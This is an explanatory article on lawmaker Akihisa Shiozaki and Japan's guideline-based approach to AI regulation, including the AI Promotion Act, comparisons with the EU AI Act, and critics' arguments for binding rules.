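# Akihisa Shiozaki's case for light-touch AI regulation in Japan

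## Who is Akihisa Shiozaki, and what is Japan's light-touch model?

Akihisa Shiozaki (born 1976) is a Japanese lawyer and politician who has helped write the AI policy papers of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) since 2023. The papers favour guidelines, existing statutes and a minimum of new binding rules over a comprehensive AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. The government has taken much the same approach, and Japan's one general AI statute, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, sets no penalties. People usually call this combination Japan's "light-touch" model. In 2026, however, first the party and then the government proposed some targeted binding rules.

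### Shiozaki's career and present post

Shiozaki studied law at the University of Tokyo and worked as a lawyer before entering politics. In the 2021 general election he won the lower-house district of Ehime 1st, which his father Yasuhisa Shiozaki, a former health minister, had held until his retirement. In 2023 Masaaki Taira, an LDP colleague, launched a party project team on generative AI, and Shiozaki took part in its work. By 2026 the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 handled the subject (web3 is a loose name for internet services built on blockchains). Taira chaired the subcommittee and Shiozaki was its secretary-general.

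In that post he "played a central role" in compiling White Paper 2.0, the party's May 2026 AI policy paper, according to News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*. The article summarises the paper's argument that Japan should keep the ability to make its own decisions about critical AI technology, data and infrastructure. It draws on an interview with Shiozaki but quotes none of his answers, so it is better evidence of his role than of his opinions.

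Shiozaki is now one of eight state ministers, the deputies who rank just below ministers, in the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers*. He probably started on 18 September 2026, when the cabinet settled its list of state ministers after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's reshuffle, according to the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸) in *初副大臣会議・記念撮影* (2026). Neither page gives a start date for him by name. The Cabinet Office list doesn't show state ministers' portfolios, so he may or may not be a deputy to Toshiharu Furukawa, the full minister responsible for AI strategy, digital affairs and cybersecurity.

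Whatever his portfolio, Shiozaki has moved from the party, which sends proposals, to the government, which receives them. A state minister normally defends the government's agreed line, so what he argued as a party official in June is weak evidence of what he argues inside the government now.

### How a party paper becomes government policy

An LDP policy paper has no legal force. A project team or subcommittee drafts recommendations, the party presents them to ministers, and officials write the ones they accept into plans, budgets and bills. According to PR Times (2026), Taira told a technology summit that year, "When I create a PT (Project Team), it almost becomes national policy." He was describing his own influence in publicity material, so the claim may be exaggerated, but government documents support part of it.

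On 21 May 2026, two days after the date on White Paper 2.0, the digital minister formally received a wider set of proposals from the LDP's digital headquarters, which included the AI subcommittee. The Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) describes a presentation followed by an exchange of views. Receiving such a proposal does not commit a minister to anything. The central idea was "responsible agile governance". Agile governance means designing regulation so that officials continually review and update it as the technology changes.

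Better evidence comes from the growth of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates AI models and develops safety methods. The title of a Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, presents it as a response to the subcommittee's proposals. The subcommittee had asked the government to raise AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark. It also wanted every ministry to lend people and AISI to be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn. The same paper quotes an instruction from Prime Minister Takaichi to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain, and to gather them from all ministries, industry and universities. The two texts share a benchmark and a method of recruitment, but the prime minister did not simply copy the proposals, since the target of 200 is more than three times the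 party's first step.

The party's 2024 white paper set out the ambition to make Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country," and by 2025 the government was also using the slogan to describe national policy.

Shiozaki did not do this work alone, and Taira is the most visible of the others involved. A conference biography, *Masaaki Taira*, describes him as a former digital minister, Japan's first minister for cyber security and a third-generation wholesaler at a Tokyo produce market. Takuya Hirai, another former digital minister, now leads the party's work in the field. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* that Hirai chaired the first meeting of a new party headquarters for AI and digital society on 13 October 2026. Members heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI. Several of them then called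 for closer ties between the company, AISI and the government's cybersecurity office. The party did not announce what it would propose as a result, or when.

Lawyers and scholars from outside parliament also contributed through a working group under the project team. In February 2024, volunteers from that group published a draft law that would have imposed legal obligations on developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

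The title page of White Paper 2.0, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), lists the party's digital headquarters and the subcommittee as authors and names no individual, which limits what can be attributed to Shiozaki personally. He helped prepare the paper's positions and presumably accepted them, but he may not have chosen all of them on his own.

### Soft law, hard law and sectoral law

Arguments about the model use the terms "soft law" and "hard law". Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and codes that a government issues or endorses but that carry no legal penalty. A health ministry's advice on how much salt to eat is an example. Hard law consists of binding rules, made by a legislature or by an agency under its authority, that officials can enforce with orders or penalties. The deadline for a tax return is hard law because the tax office can charge late filers extra.

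Sectoral law means the existing statutes for a particular field, such as medical devices, finance or road traffic, which also apply when someone uses AI in that field. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the rules on medical devices apply to it even if their drafters never thought about AI. Sectoral law is nearly always hard law, so Japan has many binding rules that cover AI even without a binding AI statute.

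### Existing statutes

Japan enforces this model mostly through those older statutes. A company that misuses personal data, infringes copyright or breaks a safety rule faces the same penalties whether or not it used AI to do so. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how this works. When an employer uses AI to evaluate staff, or a bank uses it to score borrowers, Japan applies its ordinary labour and financial rules and adds no special duty because a machine made the assessment. It also has no general requirement that a human oversee the system.

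CSIS points out that Japan's model affects when regulators act. Where a law prescribes a process, such as keeping technical documentation, a regulator can act as soon as a company skips a step. In Japan, the decision to enforce depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred. This spares careful companies a good deal of paperwork, but it also means the authorities tend to act after the damage is done.

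Old laws can prevent the use of AI as well as restrict it. Many Japanese rules required a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site, which ruled out automated systems however good they were. The government began reviewing these "analog regulations" in 2021, and by the end of May 2025 it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it had targeted, about 98 percent. The revised rules let a company use AI in place of a human inspector, but they still do not specify which systems are good enough, or who is liable when one fails and the company breaches its duties. CSIS expects that companies will struggle to rely on AI for compliance until these questions are settled, and it looks to AISI's work on safety evaluation for part of the answer.

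Japanese privacy law generally requires a person's consent before a business passes their personal data to a third party. In 2025 the privacy regulator was considering loosening this rule too, with an exception for data that businesses would use only to produce statistics, a category that includes AI development. The main difficulty is checking that recipients use the data only for that purpose. The regulator's suggestions included publicly disclosing the transfer and requiring a written agreement between the parties. So Japan's light-touch policy has involved a lot of legislative work, much of it on laws that don't mention AI.

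### The voluntary guidelines

The Japanese government supplements the statutes with the AI Guidelines for Business, its voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. It first issued the guidelines in April 2024 and released version 1.2 in March 2026. They cover risk management, documentation, transparency and quality control, largely the same elements that the EU AI Act makes compulsory for providers of high-risk systems.

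They can still matter in practice. The government also publishes a checklist for contracts on the use and development of AI, and once a customer writes a recommended safeguard into a contract, the supplier is legally bound to provide it. Public purchasing works in a similar way. Under separate guidelines for the state's own use of generative AI, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and an advisory board at the Digital Agency advises on high-risk uses. Those guidelines include flowcharts and model checklists, which CSIS regards as useful references for private companies too. The existence of these guidelines doesn't show how many companies follow them.

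The government produced a further guideline in December 2025 under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act, which requires it to draw up guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Japan's main reference point for those norms is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023 to agree common principles for advanced AI. The guideline has more standing than the business guidelines because parliament ordered it, but companies have no enforceable duty to follow it and face no penalty under the Act if they depart from it.

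### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament approved the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into effect on 1 September. Japanese lawyers call it a fundamental law, a statute that sets principles and directs government policy but leaves detailed rules for later. Its motive was largely economic. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, explains in *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* that the government was reacting to low AI adoption and investment. A Cabinet Office summary of the law cited a ranking that put Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

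The Act creates an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all other cabinet ministers are members. The headquarters prepares a national basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts. At its fifth meeting, on 10 July 2026, the headquarters agreed on a draft of the second basic plan, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). The plan promises public and private investment in AI for particular industries and in robotics.

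Under Article 7, businesses are to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and to cooperate with national and local government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the cooperation clause the only direct obligation on private companies and classes it as a duty of reasonable effort, which is common in Japanese legislation. CSIS likewise considers it legally non-binding.

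Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. It has the government gather information on AI trends and analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Those measures cannot include fines, because the Act has no penalties. According to CSIS, officials are also supposed to avoid heavy burdens and excessive demands for information, and to respect trade secrets. The government can also use what it learns to amend its guidelines, its basic plan or other laws.

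Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants because it relies on faulty data. Officials could study the case under Article 16 and advise the lender to correct the system, but the Act would not let them fine the lender for refusing. If the lender also breached privacy law or financial regulation, the regulator for that field could use its own powers and the penalties in that law. If no existing statute covered the harm, the government could only try to persuade the lender or ask parliament for a new rule, which would take longer.

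In 2025, when the Act was new, the Future of Privacy Forum cited Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to name companies in serious cases, and suggested that the damage to their reputations could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. South Korea's AI law also aims to promote the industry, but it lets the government issue corrective orders and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about 21,000 US dollars. Although that is a small sum for a large developer, the law makes refusing to comply unlawful in a way that Japan's Act does not.

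The government is already reviewing the Act. In July 2026 Takaichi promised to re-examine it and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told Furukawa to press ahead with that review and to strengthen AISI further (首相官邸, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026). Kihara wanted an interim report by the end of the year on how to spread AI through the economy and public services. He left decisions on how to strengthen AI governance until early 2027.

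## Why does Shiozaki prefer guidelines and existing law to an EU-style statute?

Supporters of guidelines argue first that parliaments take years to write and amend a statute, while AI changes in months. They add that existing laws already cover many of the harms, and that Japan has a lot to gain from wider adoption because it uses so little AI. These arguments come mainly from LDP white papers. Shiozaki's own explanation is hard to find, though his website or the parliamentary record may contain one.

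The closest thing to an explanation from Shiozaki is a paraphrase from January 2026. In *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, Kwaak (2026) paraphrased him as saying that Japan does not want to compete head-on with general-purpose American models such as GPT and Claude. He expected Japanese models trained for specific uses to complement the foreign ones, within a framework of regulation. So he cares about adoption and accepts some rules, but the paraphrase does not specify whether he meant guidelines or statutes.

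The 2023 white paper is the next best evidence. The McCain Institute, an American think tank, calls Shiozaki the paper's lead author in its profile *Akihisa Shiozaki*. The paper names only the project team, chaired by Taira, and thanks an outside working group of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant for extensive help with drafting. The title page of the 2024 white paper also names only the team, so both papers, like White Paper 2.0, should be treated with caution as evidence of Shiozaki's personal views.

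### Statutes fall behind the technology

In a 30 March 2023 draft of the LDP's (自民党) *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the team wrote that hard law alone could not cover every gap in such a fast-moving field. It wanted the government to combine laws with guidelines and technical standards, and to update these as the technology and its uses changed. A year later, in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), it warned that rigid rules could leave the authorities permanently a step behind.

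The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021 with no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for such models while still negotiating the rest of the law.

However, speed is a better argument against detailed statutes than against binding rules in general. A parliament can put a stable duty in a law and let ministries update the details. Okada, a lawyer in the party's working group, agreed in a May 2023 paper for the government's AI Strategy Council that rules become outdated in fast-moving fields and can hold back innovation, but he considered a choice between hard and soft law unproductive. A well-designed binding rule can protect people's rights and help companies predict what the authorities will accept.

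Officials have since looked for ways to make and amend binding law more quickly. A June 2026 draft on regulatory reform in the AI era is based on the view that the usual process of amending laws can't keep up. It proposes more use of guidelines, but also statutes designed for frequent updating. Seven members of the government's regulatory reform council went further in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai (落合), Nakamuro (中室) and colleagues, 2026). They recommended rules that specify a result and leave the method open. For a self-driving car, such a rule might set a maximum accident rate without prescribing the sensors. They also wanted new or stricter rules where the risk justified them.

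### Existing law already covers many harms

Hiroki Habuka, a law professor, presented to the LDP team in February 2024. A year later, he argued for relying on existing statutes at an event recorded in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). In his view, AI amplifies risks that society already faces, which favours sectoral law and guidelines over one law for all AI. Okada similarly proposed separating new problems from old ones and checking whether existing law can handle them before writing new rules.

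The government adopted this order of preference. JD Supra's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* describes a February 2025 interim report in which the government's advisers recommended relying on existing laws and guidelines as far as possible and adding regulation only where companies' voluntary measures fell short.

The party's papers leave open whether existing law is enough. In 2023 the team described reliance on medical and transport law as Japan's current practice, but asked whether that would remain sufficient. It said the government should consider legislation on serious violations of human rights, threats to national security and improper interference in democracy. In 2024 it asked the government to examine whether the laws on medicine, finance and automated driving needed revision.

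Sectoral law also works less well for general-purpose models. The same model may help a doctor, a bank clerk and a criminal, and the medical regulator can't supervise all three uses. The 2024 paper allowed for this by making an exception for models that pose extremely large risks.

### Japan's lag and what it shows

The third argument is economic. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary of the 2025 bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, lists private AI investment in 2023 as about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States, nearly a hundred times as much. Britain, with a smaller economy than Japan's, attracted $3.8 billion.

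Japan also lagged in using generative AI. Only 9 percent of individuals in Japan used it, compared with 46 percent in the United States, 35 percent in Germany and 56 percent in China. Among companies, 47 percent used it in Japan and 85 percent in the United States.

The communications ministry's 2025 white paper put the share of individuals who had used generative AI at 26.7 percent in Japan, 59.2 percent in Germany and 68.8 percent in the United States. Japan's share had nearly tripled in about a year, but its gap with the United States had grown from 37 to 42 percentage points.

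These figures show that Japan lags, but they don't show that regulation caused it. Japan had no AI statute in 2023, so it fell behind under soft law. China issued binding rules on generative AI that year and still had far more users. Germans also used AI more than the Japanese did, despite Europe's strict privacy law. Investment also depends on factors such as the supply of venture capital and where the leading developers have their headquarters.

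The 2024 white paper gives four reasons why Japanese organisations held back:

- They did not know what AI could do.
- They lacked the internal arrangements to introduce it.
- They worried about its risks or about breaking rules.
- They found the available services inadequate.

Only one of these is about regulation, and it combines fear of the law with fear of the technology. A company afraid of breaking an unclear rule may need a clearer one, and the team largely recommended clarification. It asked the government to explain how privacy, copyright and medical law apply to AI, and to answer companies' questions quickly.

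The people the team consulted may have shaped its view. An annex lists 33 meetings between April 2023 and March 2024, many with technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The team also heard from ministries, local governments and academics, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about extreme risks from AI. The list includes no trade union or consumer group.

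Some existing rules obstruct AI, and the government is still removing them. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported in November 2026 that the regulatory reform council had begun discussing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles. The council aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027. Japan's lag in AI adoption is a good reason to remove such rules but a weaker reason to avoid an AI statute, although a country with low adoption has more to lose if compliance costs deter hesitant companies.

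### Investment and the fear of isolation

In 2024, the LDP team hoped that Japan would draw talent and money from abroad by finding the world's most reasonable balance between rules and innovation. It did not estimate how much investment this would bring. It also wrote that regulation and innovation are not opposed, because people use and develop AI more readily when they feel safe.

The 2023 paper contains an argument for moving closer to Europe. The team warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules diverged too far from those abroad. Japanese companies sell across borders and build on foreign models, so the team expected the risks of a completely different system to eventually outweigh the benefits.

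That warning is somewhat weaker now that the United States and the EU have changed course. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* says that in early 2024 the United States, the EU and Japan all seemed to be moving toward major new rules. President Trump then revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the EU began to reconsider parts of its law. Japan can now stay close to American federal policy without a comprehensive statute. Companies that sell AI in Europe still have to meet the European rules, whatever Japan decides.

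### The 2024 formula

The 2024 paper combined these arguments in a proposal to use soft law as the basis and add only the minimum necessary hard law. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under the AI Guidelines for Business. The government would review sectoral laws where an AI failure could do serious damage. It would also create a narrow set of legal duties on safety and transparency for models with extremely large risks, drawing on the 2024 draft law.

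The formula keeps every existing statute in force and provides for new binding rules for the highest risks, so AI is still regulated. Yoshinaga's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) disputes the common belief that soft law means a hands-off government. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warns companies not to assume that they have nothing to comply with. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, points out that following guidelines is sometimes a condition of public support, so a company that ignores them may lose its funding.

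The formula's weak point is the phrase "minimum necessary", which people who want no new law and people who want a fairly strict one could both endorse. The team left the government to decide which models the law should cover and what their developers should have to do.

Japan and the EU agree that riskier uses of AI call for stricter rules. Ogawa (小川, 2024), in *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed Japanese businesses and surveyed citizens, and found wide acceptance of this principle in both groups. The guidelines issued under the AI Promotion Act also follow it. As Clifford Chance (2026) summarises them, organisations should assess risk by sector, use and purpose and take proportionate measures. The main difference is that companies in Japan mostly judge the risk themselves, while the EU legislature has sorted many uses by risk in advance and attached penalties.

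### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act divides uses of AI into tiers. It regulates general-purpose models separately, because their developers can't know every use in advance. The dates below come from the text the EU adopted in 2024.

| Category | Example | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
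| High risk | Screening job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency risk | A customer service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties for the tier | None |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |

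Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. Smaller companies generally face the lower of the two amounts.

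As of December 2026, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply, though models already on the market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. If that delay has become law, the hiring duties do not yet apply. Otherwise they have applied since August 2026. Either way, the EU passed a detailed law before companies had the standards they needed to follow it, which lends some support to the Japanese argument about speed.

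### Example: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a supplier sells software that ranks job applications, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. The software has learned from the employer's past hiring, which favoured men, and it gives women lower scores.

Under the EU's high-risk rules, the supplier does most of the work before the sale. It must examine its training data for bias, manage the risks, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. It then assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database. The employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the software is being used.

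If the supplier never checked its data, the authorities can order it to correct or withdraw the product and fine it up to the 3 percent limit, even before a woman loses a job. Rejected applicants can also ask the employer to explain the software's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and can still sue under discrimination law. If the software also judged candidates' emotions from video interviews, the ban would normally apply, with its higher fines.

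In Japan, the guidelines advise both companies to assess the risk of bias, but neither has a specific legal duty to do so before using the software. The binding rules come from older laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires employers to give men and women equal opportunities in recruitment. The Employment Security Act limits the personal information they may collect from applicants, and privacy law requires them to specify what they will use it for.

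If the labour ministry learns of the discrimination, it can advise the employer, recommend changes and publish the employer's name if the employer ignores the recommendation. An employer that refuses to report to the ministry or lies to it risks a fine of up to 200,000 yen, roughly $1,300. A rejected applicant can sue for damages, but she may never learn that software ranked her. The supplier has no comparable duty under the equal opportunity law unless it is also the employer, though it may be liable to its customer under their contract. Officials could also study the case and issue guidance under Article 16.

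In 2019, for example, Recruit Career, which ran a large Japanese job site, was selling employers scores that predicted how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. It had passed on some students' data without proper consent. After the practice became public, the company ended the service, and the privacy regulator formally told it to improve its handling of data. Parliament tightened the privacy law the following year. The existing system led to a better rule, but only after the company had sold the scores.

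Japan's side of this comparison may soon change. On 27 November 2026, Nippon.com's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that the government intends to add penalties to the AI law. Whether the penalties would affect a hiring tool depends on which systems and duties the revised law covers.

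## What do critics say voluntary rules fail to do, and what are the replies?

Critics say that rules without penalties do not bind unwilling companies, that voluntary compliance needs a law behind it, and that the Japanese public wants more protection than it has. The Communist Party attacks the government, while the scholars write about the Japanese model in general. None of them singles out Shiozaki or focuses mainly on the LDP's white papers. However, the LDP's AI subcommittee answered some of the criticism in White Paper 2.0 and conceded part of it.

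### Copyright and unwilling companies

Copyright has been the hardest test so far of rules without penalties. Foreign companies' video generators have produced widely shared clips that closely resemble famous Japanese works. In February 2026, TikTok's Japanese arm reported to the LDP subcommittee on one such generator, Seedance 2.0, made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

Japan amended its Copyright Act to make AI training easier, so developers can often train on a work without the owner's permission. The owner can still sue over what the model produces, but generally has to show that the output both resembles the work and derives from it. If a manga artist finds an AI-generated video with a character much like hers, anyone can see the resemblance, but only the developer knows whether her manga was in the training data.

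The government responded with a code of principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. *Shimbun Akahata* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, described the draft in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* after an expert panel approved it on 18 August 2026. The code covers Japanese and foreign companies and asks them to do three things:

- Publish an outline of their training methods and data, including the programs they use to collect material from the web.
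- Tell rightsholders who are taking legal steps, or who supply a link to a page carrying their work, whether the training data includes it.
- Answer users who want to check where an output came from, under certain conditions.

Under the code, companies should also avoid collecting data from pirate sites, but they do not have to disclose sensitive information. A company that accepts the code notifies the government and states on its website how it follows each principle or why it does not, an approach lawyers call "comply or explain". The government said it wanted to balance innovation with protecting rights, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

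The opposition newspaper *Akahata* called the code gutted regulation that strongly reflected the wishes of industry. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the Japanese public was also sceptical because the code was not binding, although this was a news item on a gaming site, not a survey.

The Cabinet Office began accepting notifications on 26 October. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on the first day, including Google and SB Intuitions. Google and ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said they would not answer rightsholders' queries about individual web addresses. The code allows companies to decline if they explain why, so this was not a breach. Officials do not review the filings, but anyone can read them. The manga artist can therefore find out how Google collects data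 in general, but Google won't answer if she asks about the web address of her manga.

The first day's filings are weak evidence of how many companies will eventually take part. The two refusals matter more, because they concern the information that a rightsholder most needs for a lawsuit. Corporate governance codes also use "comply or explain", but shareholders who dislike an explanation can sell their shares or vote against the directors, while an artist has no similar power over an AI developer.

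The LDP subcommittee's reply is that pressure and lawsuits can do much of the work. In White Paper 2.0, it reported that requests from the government and the party had led to some improvements by foreign companies. It also observed that few Japanese rightsholders had sued. Abroad, it argued, lawsuits and licensing deals had grown side by side, so enforcing rights and selling permission could support each other. It wanted the government to:

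- press services that often generate infringing material to explain their safeguards and training data, and follow up with guidance under the AI Promotion Act;
- find out which legal and practical obstacles stop rightsholders from enforcing their rights;
- develop model contracts and test ways of tracking data and sharing revenue.

These measures would help an artist who wants to license her work to a willing company. If the company is unwilling, the first measure still ends in guidance that it can refuse. The subcommittee acknowledged that, more broadly, Japan has few effective ways to deal with AI harms that existing law does not cover.

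Members of parliament had seen this gap before the AI Promotion Act passed. On 27 May 2025, the day before the final vote, the upper house's cabinet committee adopted a supplementary resolution on the bill. In it, the committee asked the government to work out effective measures for foreign companies and for companies that do not respond to guidance, and to take any necessary steps. The committee also asked for a review of intellectual property and publicity rights, with new legislation if needed. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but this one shows that concern about uncooperative companies extended beyond the Communist Party.

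Publishers are also looking for protection outside Japan. In October 2026 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association joined SPUR, an international coalition that seeks fair terms for AI companies' use of published content. The coalition has more than 80 members in 20 countries and is promoting a technical standard to that end, according to 久遠 (2026), in *パブリッシャー連合SPUR、加盟80団体超へ ニューヨーク・タイムズや日本新聞協会も参加*. The move suggests that newspapers do not want to depend on the government's code alone, though it is not a verdict on the code itself.

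### Imitated voices

Voice actors have a different legal problem, because copyright protects a recording or a script but not the sound of a person's voice. An AI system that has learned to imitate an actor can read new lines without copying any of her recordings.

In April 2026, the subcommittee met groups concerned about voice AI. In White Paper 2.0, it asked ministries to clarify that publishing an unauthorised imitation of a performer's voice sometimes infringes the right of publicity. Japanese courts developed this right to protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity. The right may therefore do little for an unknown actor whose name does not attract customers, even if she loses work to a cheap imitation.

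The subcommittee seems to have recognised that clarifying the law might not be enough, because it also called for continued discussion of whether binding law is needed to protect voices. It made no such suggestion in its copyright proposals. Shiozaki's views on either dispute are hard to find.

### Why companies might comply anyway

Kyoko Yoshinaga, a scholar of AI law at Keio University, offers the fullest defence of the Japanese model. She argues that Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines even when the law does not require it, because companies that ignore them risk damaging their reputations, losing government support or provoking stricter rules later. In her view, companies fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties.

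Ministries also invite leading companies onto the commissions that draft guidelines, and companies find it harder to ignore rules they helped write. Yoshinaga adds that many technology companies were already following the three older guidelines that the government merged into the AI Guidelines for Business.

She explains why companies might follow the guidelines but gives no figures on how many do. Ogawa, a legal scholar, interviewed 13 Japanese companies and found some support for her argument. Six said they managed AI risks out of a sense of social responsibility. However, three said that some other companies weren't aware enough of the risks or did too little about them.

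The copyright code also gives mixed evidence. Google filed on the first day though it had no duty to, as Yoshinaga's account would predict. But both Google and ABEJA were willing to refuse individual queries publicly, so concern for their reputations was not enough to make either company agree to answer them, even though ABEJA is Japanese. Yoshinaga says that foreign companies that ignore guidelines could face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight. But officials need a legal power to restrict a company's operations, and the AI Promotion Act does not give them one.

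Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust and voluntary compliance. She writes that the government may need stronger regulation if these do not produce responsible development and use of AI. She and the critics therefore disagree partly about whether voluntary compliance has already failed.

Guidelines have more force when government subsidies depend on following them. Baker McKenzie describes the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts, which are meant to protect farmers' know-how. When a farmer or cooperative uses a government subsidy to buy smart farming equipment, the contract for the system must follow the guidelines. A supplier that refuses the terms loses its subsidised customers, although it can still legally sell to others. The firm says some scholars call such rules "semi-hard law".

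The government can also encourage compliance when it buys AI. Yoshinaga points out that the Digital Agency's purchasing guidelines apply the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to government contracts. A large foreign developer that wants those contracts has a reason to comply.

This is a good reply to the claim that guidelines never bind anyone, but its scope is limited. A company that sells video subscriptions to the public may receive no Japanese subsidy and want no government contract. The farming guidelines work because a supplier loses business if it ignores them, which lends some support to the critics' view that rules need consequences.

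### Shimpo's case for a legal base

Some scholars would keep a large role for voluntary effort but back it with a statute. The most detailed plan comes from Fumio Shimpo (新保史生, 2023), in *AI 規正論*. Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, criticises what he calls the avoidance of legal regulation, a policy that began with draft government guidelines in 2017, before Shiozaki entered parliament. He writes that it kept Japan in step with the United States but left it watching while the EU set the rules.

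Shimpo's best evidence is a warning the economy ministry gave in its own 2021 AI guidelines, that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding document. He also complains that people in the Japanese debate treat regulation as if it meant prohibition, and worry about harm to innovations that do not exist. He adds that some companies hesitate to launch services because there are no rules.

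Shimpo's alternative is conformity assessment, which means checking a product against technical standards before it goes on sale. Japan already does this for electrical goods, which carry a "PSE" mark to show that they meet safety standards. Under his plan, a statute would define which AI systems need a check. The government would set technical standards for those systems and a standard for how companies manage them. Assessors would test compliance, and approved systems would carry a mark. The plan also includes a new supervisory commission.

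Companies would have some freedom in how they met the standards, but they could not skip the assessment. A supplier of hiring software, for example, might have to show that it had checked its data for bias before an employer could buy the product. That would address a weakness of the present system, in which officials mostly act after someone has been harmed.

The plan borrows heavily from the EU AI Act, which was still a draft when Shimpo wrote. He considered adopting European standards but preferred to try Japanese ones. He hoped for a "Kasumigaseki effect", named after Tokyo's ministry district, to rival the "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adopt EU rules to keep access to the EU market. He admitted that this was unlikely because work on international standards was already under way.

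Shimpo recognised that trading partners might see the assessments as a trade barrier, and that Japan would have to revise its standards for certification bodies or write new ones. The EU's trouble with unfinished standards suggests that Japan could have similar problems.

Businesses may like the idea more than its critics expect. Four of the companies Ogawa interviewed wanted an independent body to certify that AI systems were safe, because a certificate would protect their reputations and make internal approval easier. One worried that small companies might not cope and that other countries might not recognise the certificate.

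The AI Promotion Act has since given Shimpo a small part of what he wanted by requiring the government to issue guidelines, but it did not create compulsory standards or a supervisory commission. In October 2026, the Communist Party's members of parliament used *「AI開発」に関する政府への申し入れ* (日本共産党, 2026) to demand an oversight body with its own powers and expertise, independent of both the government and AI companies. They also told the government to stop putting promotion first and to urge the United States and China to halt development of the most advanced AI, which goes well beyond Shimpo's proposal. AISI is not independent of the government and cannot order a developer to change a model.

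### What the public and businesses want

The government itself cited public unease as a reason for the AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office summary of the bill includes these results from a 2023 survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm:

| Country | Think current rules and laws make AI safe to use | Think AI needs regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13% | 77% |
| United States | 30% | 67% |
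| Germany | 39% | 65% |
| China | 74% | 56% |

In KPMG's survey, Japan had the least confidence in its existing rules and the most demand for regulation. It is a little odd that the government used these figures to support a law without penalties. But the figures do not show what kind of regulation people wanted, and the survey was done before Japan had either the AI Guidelines for Business or the Act.

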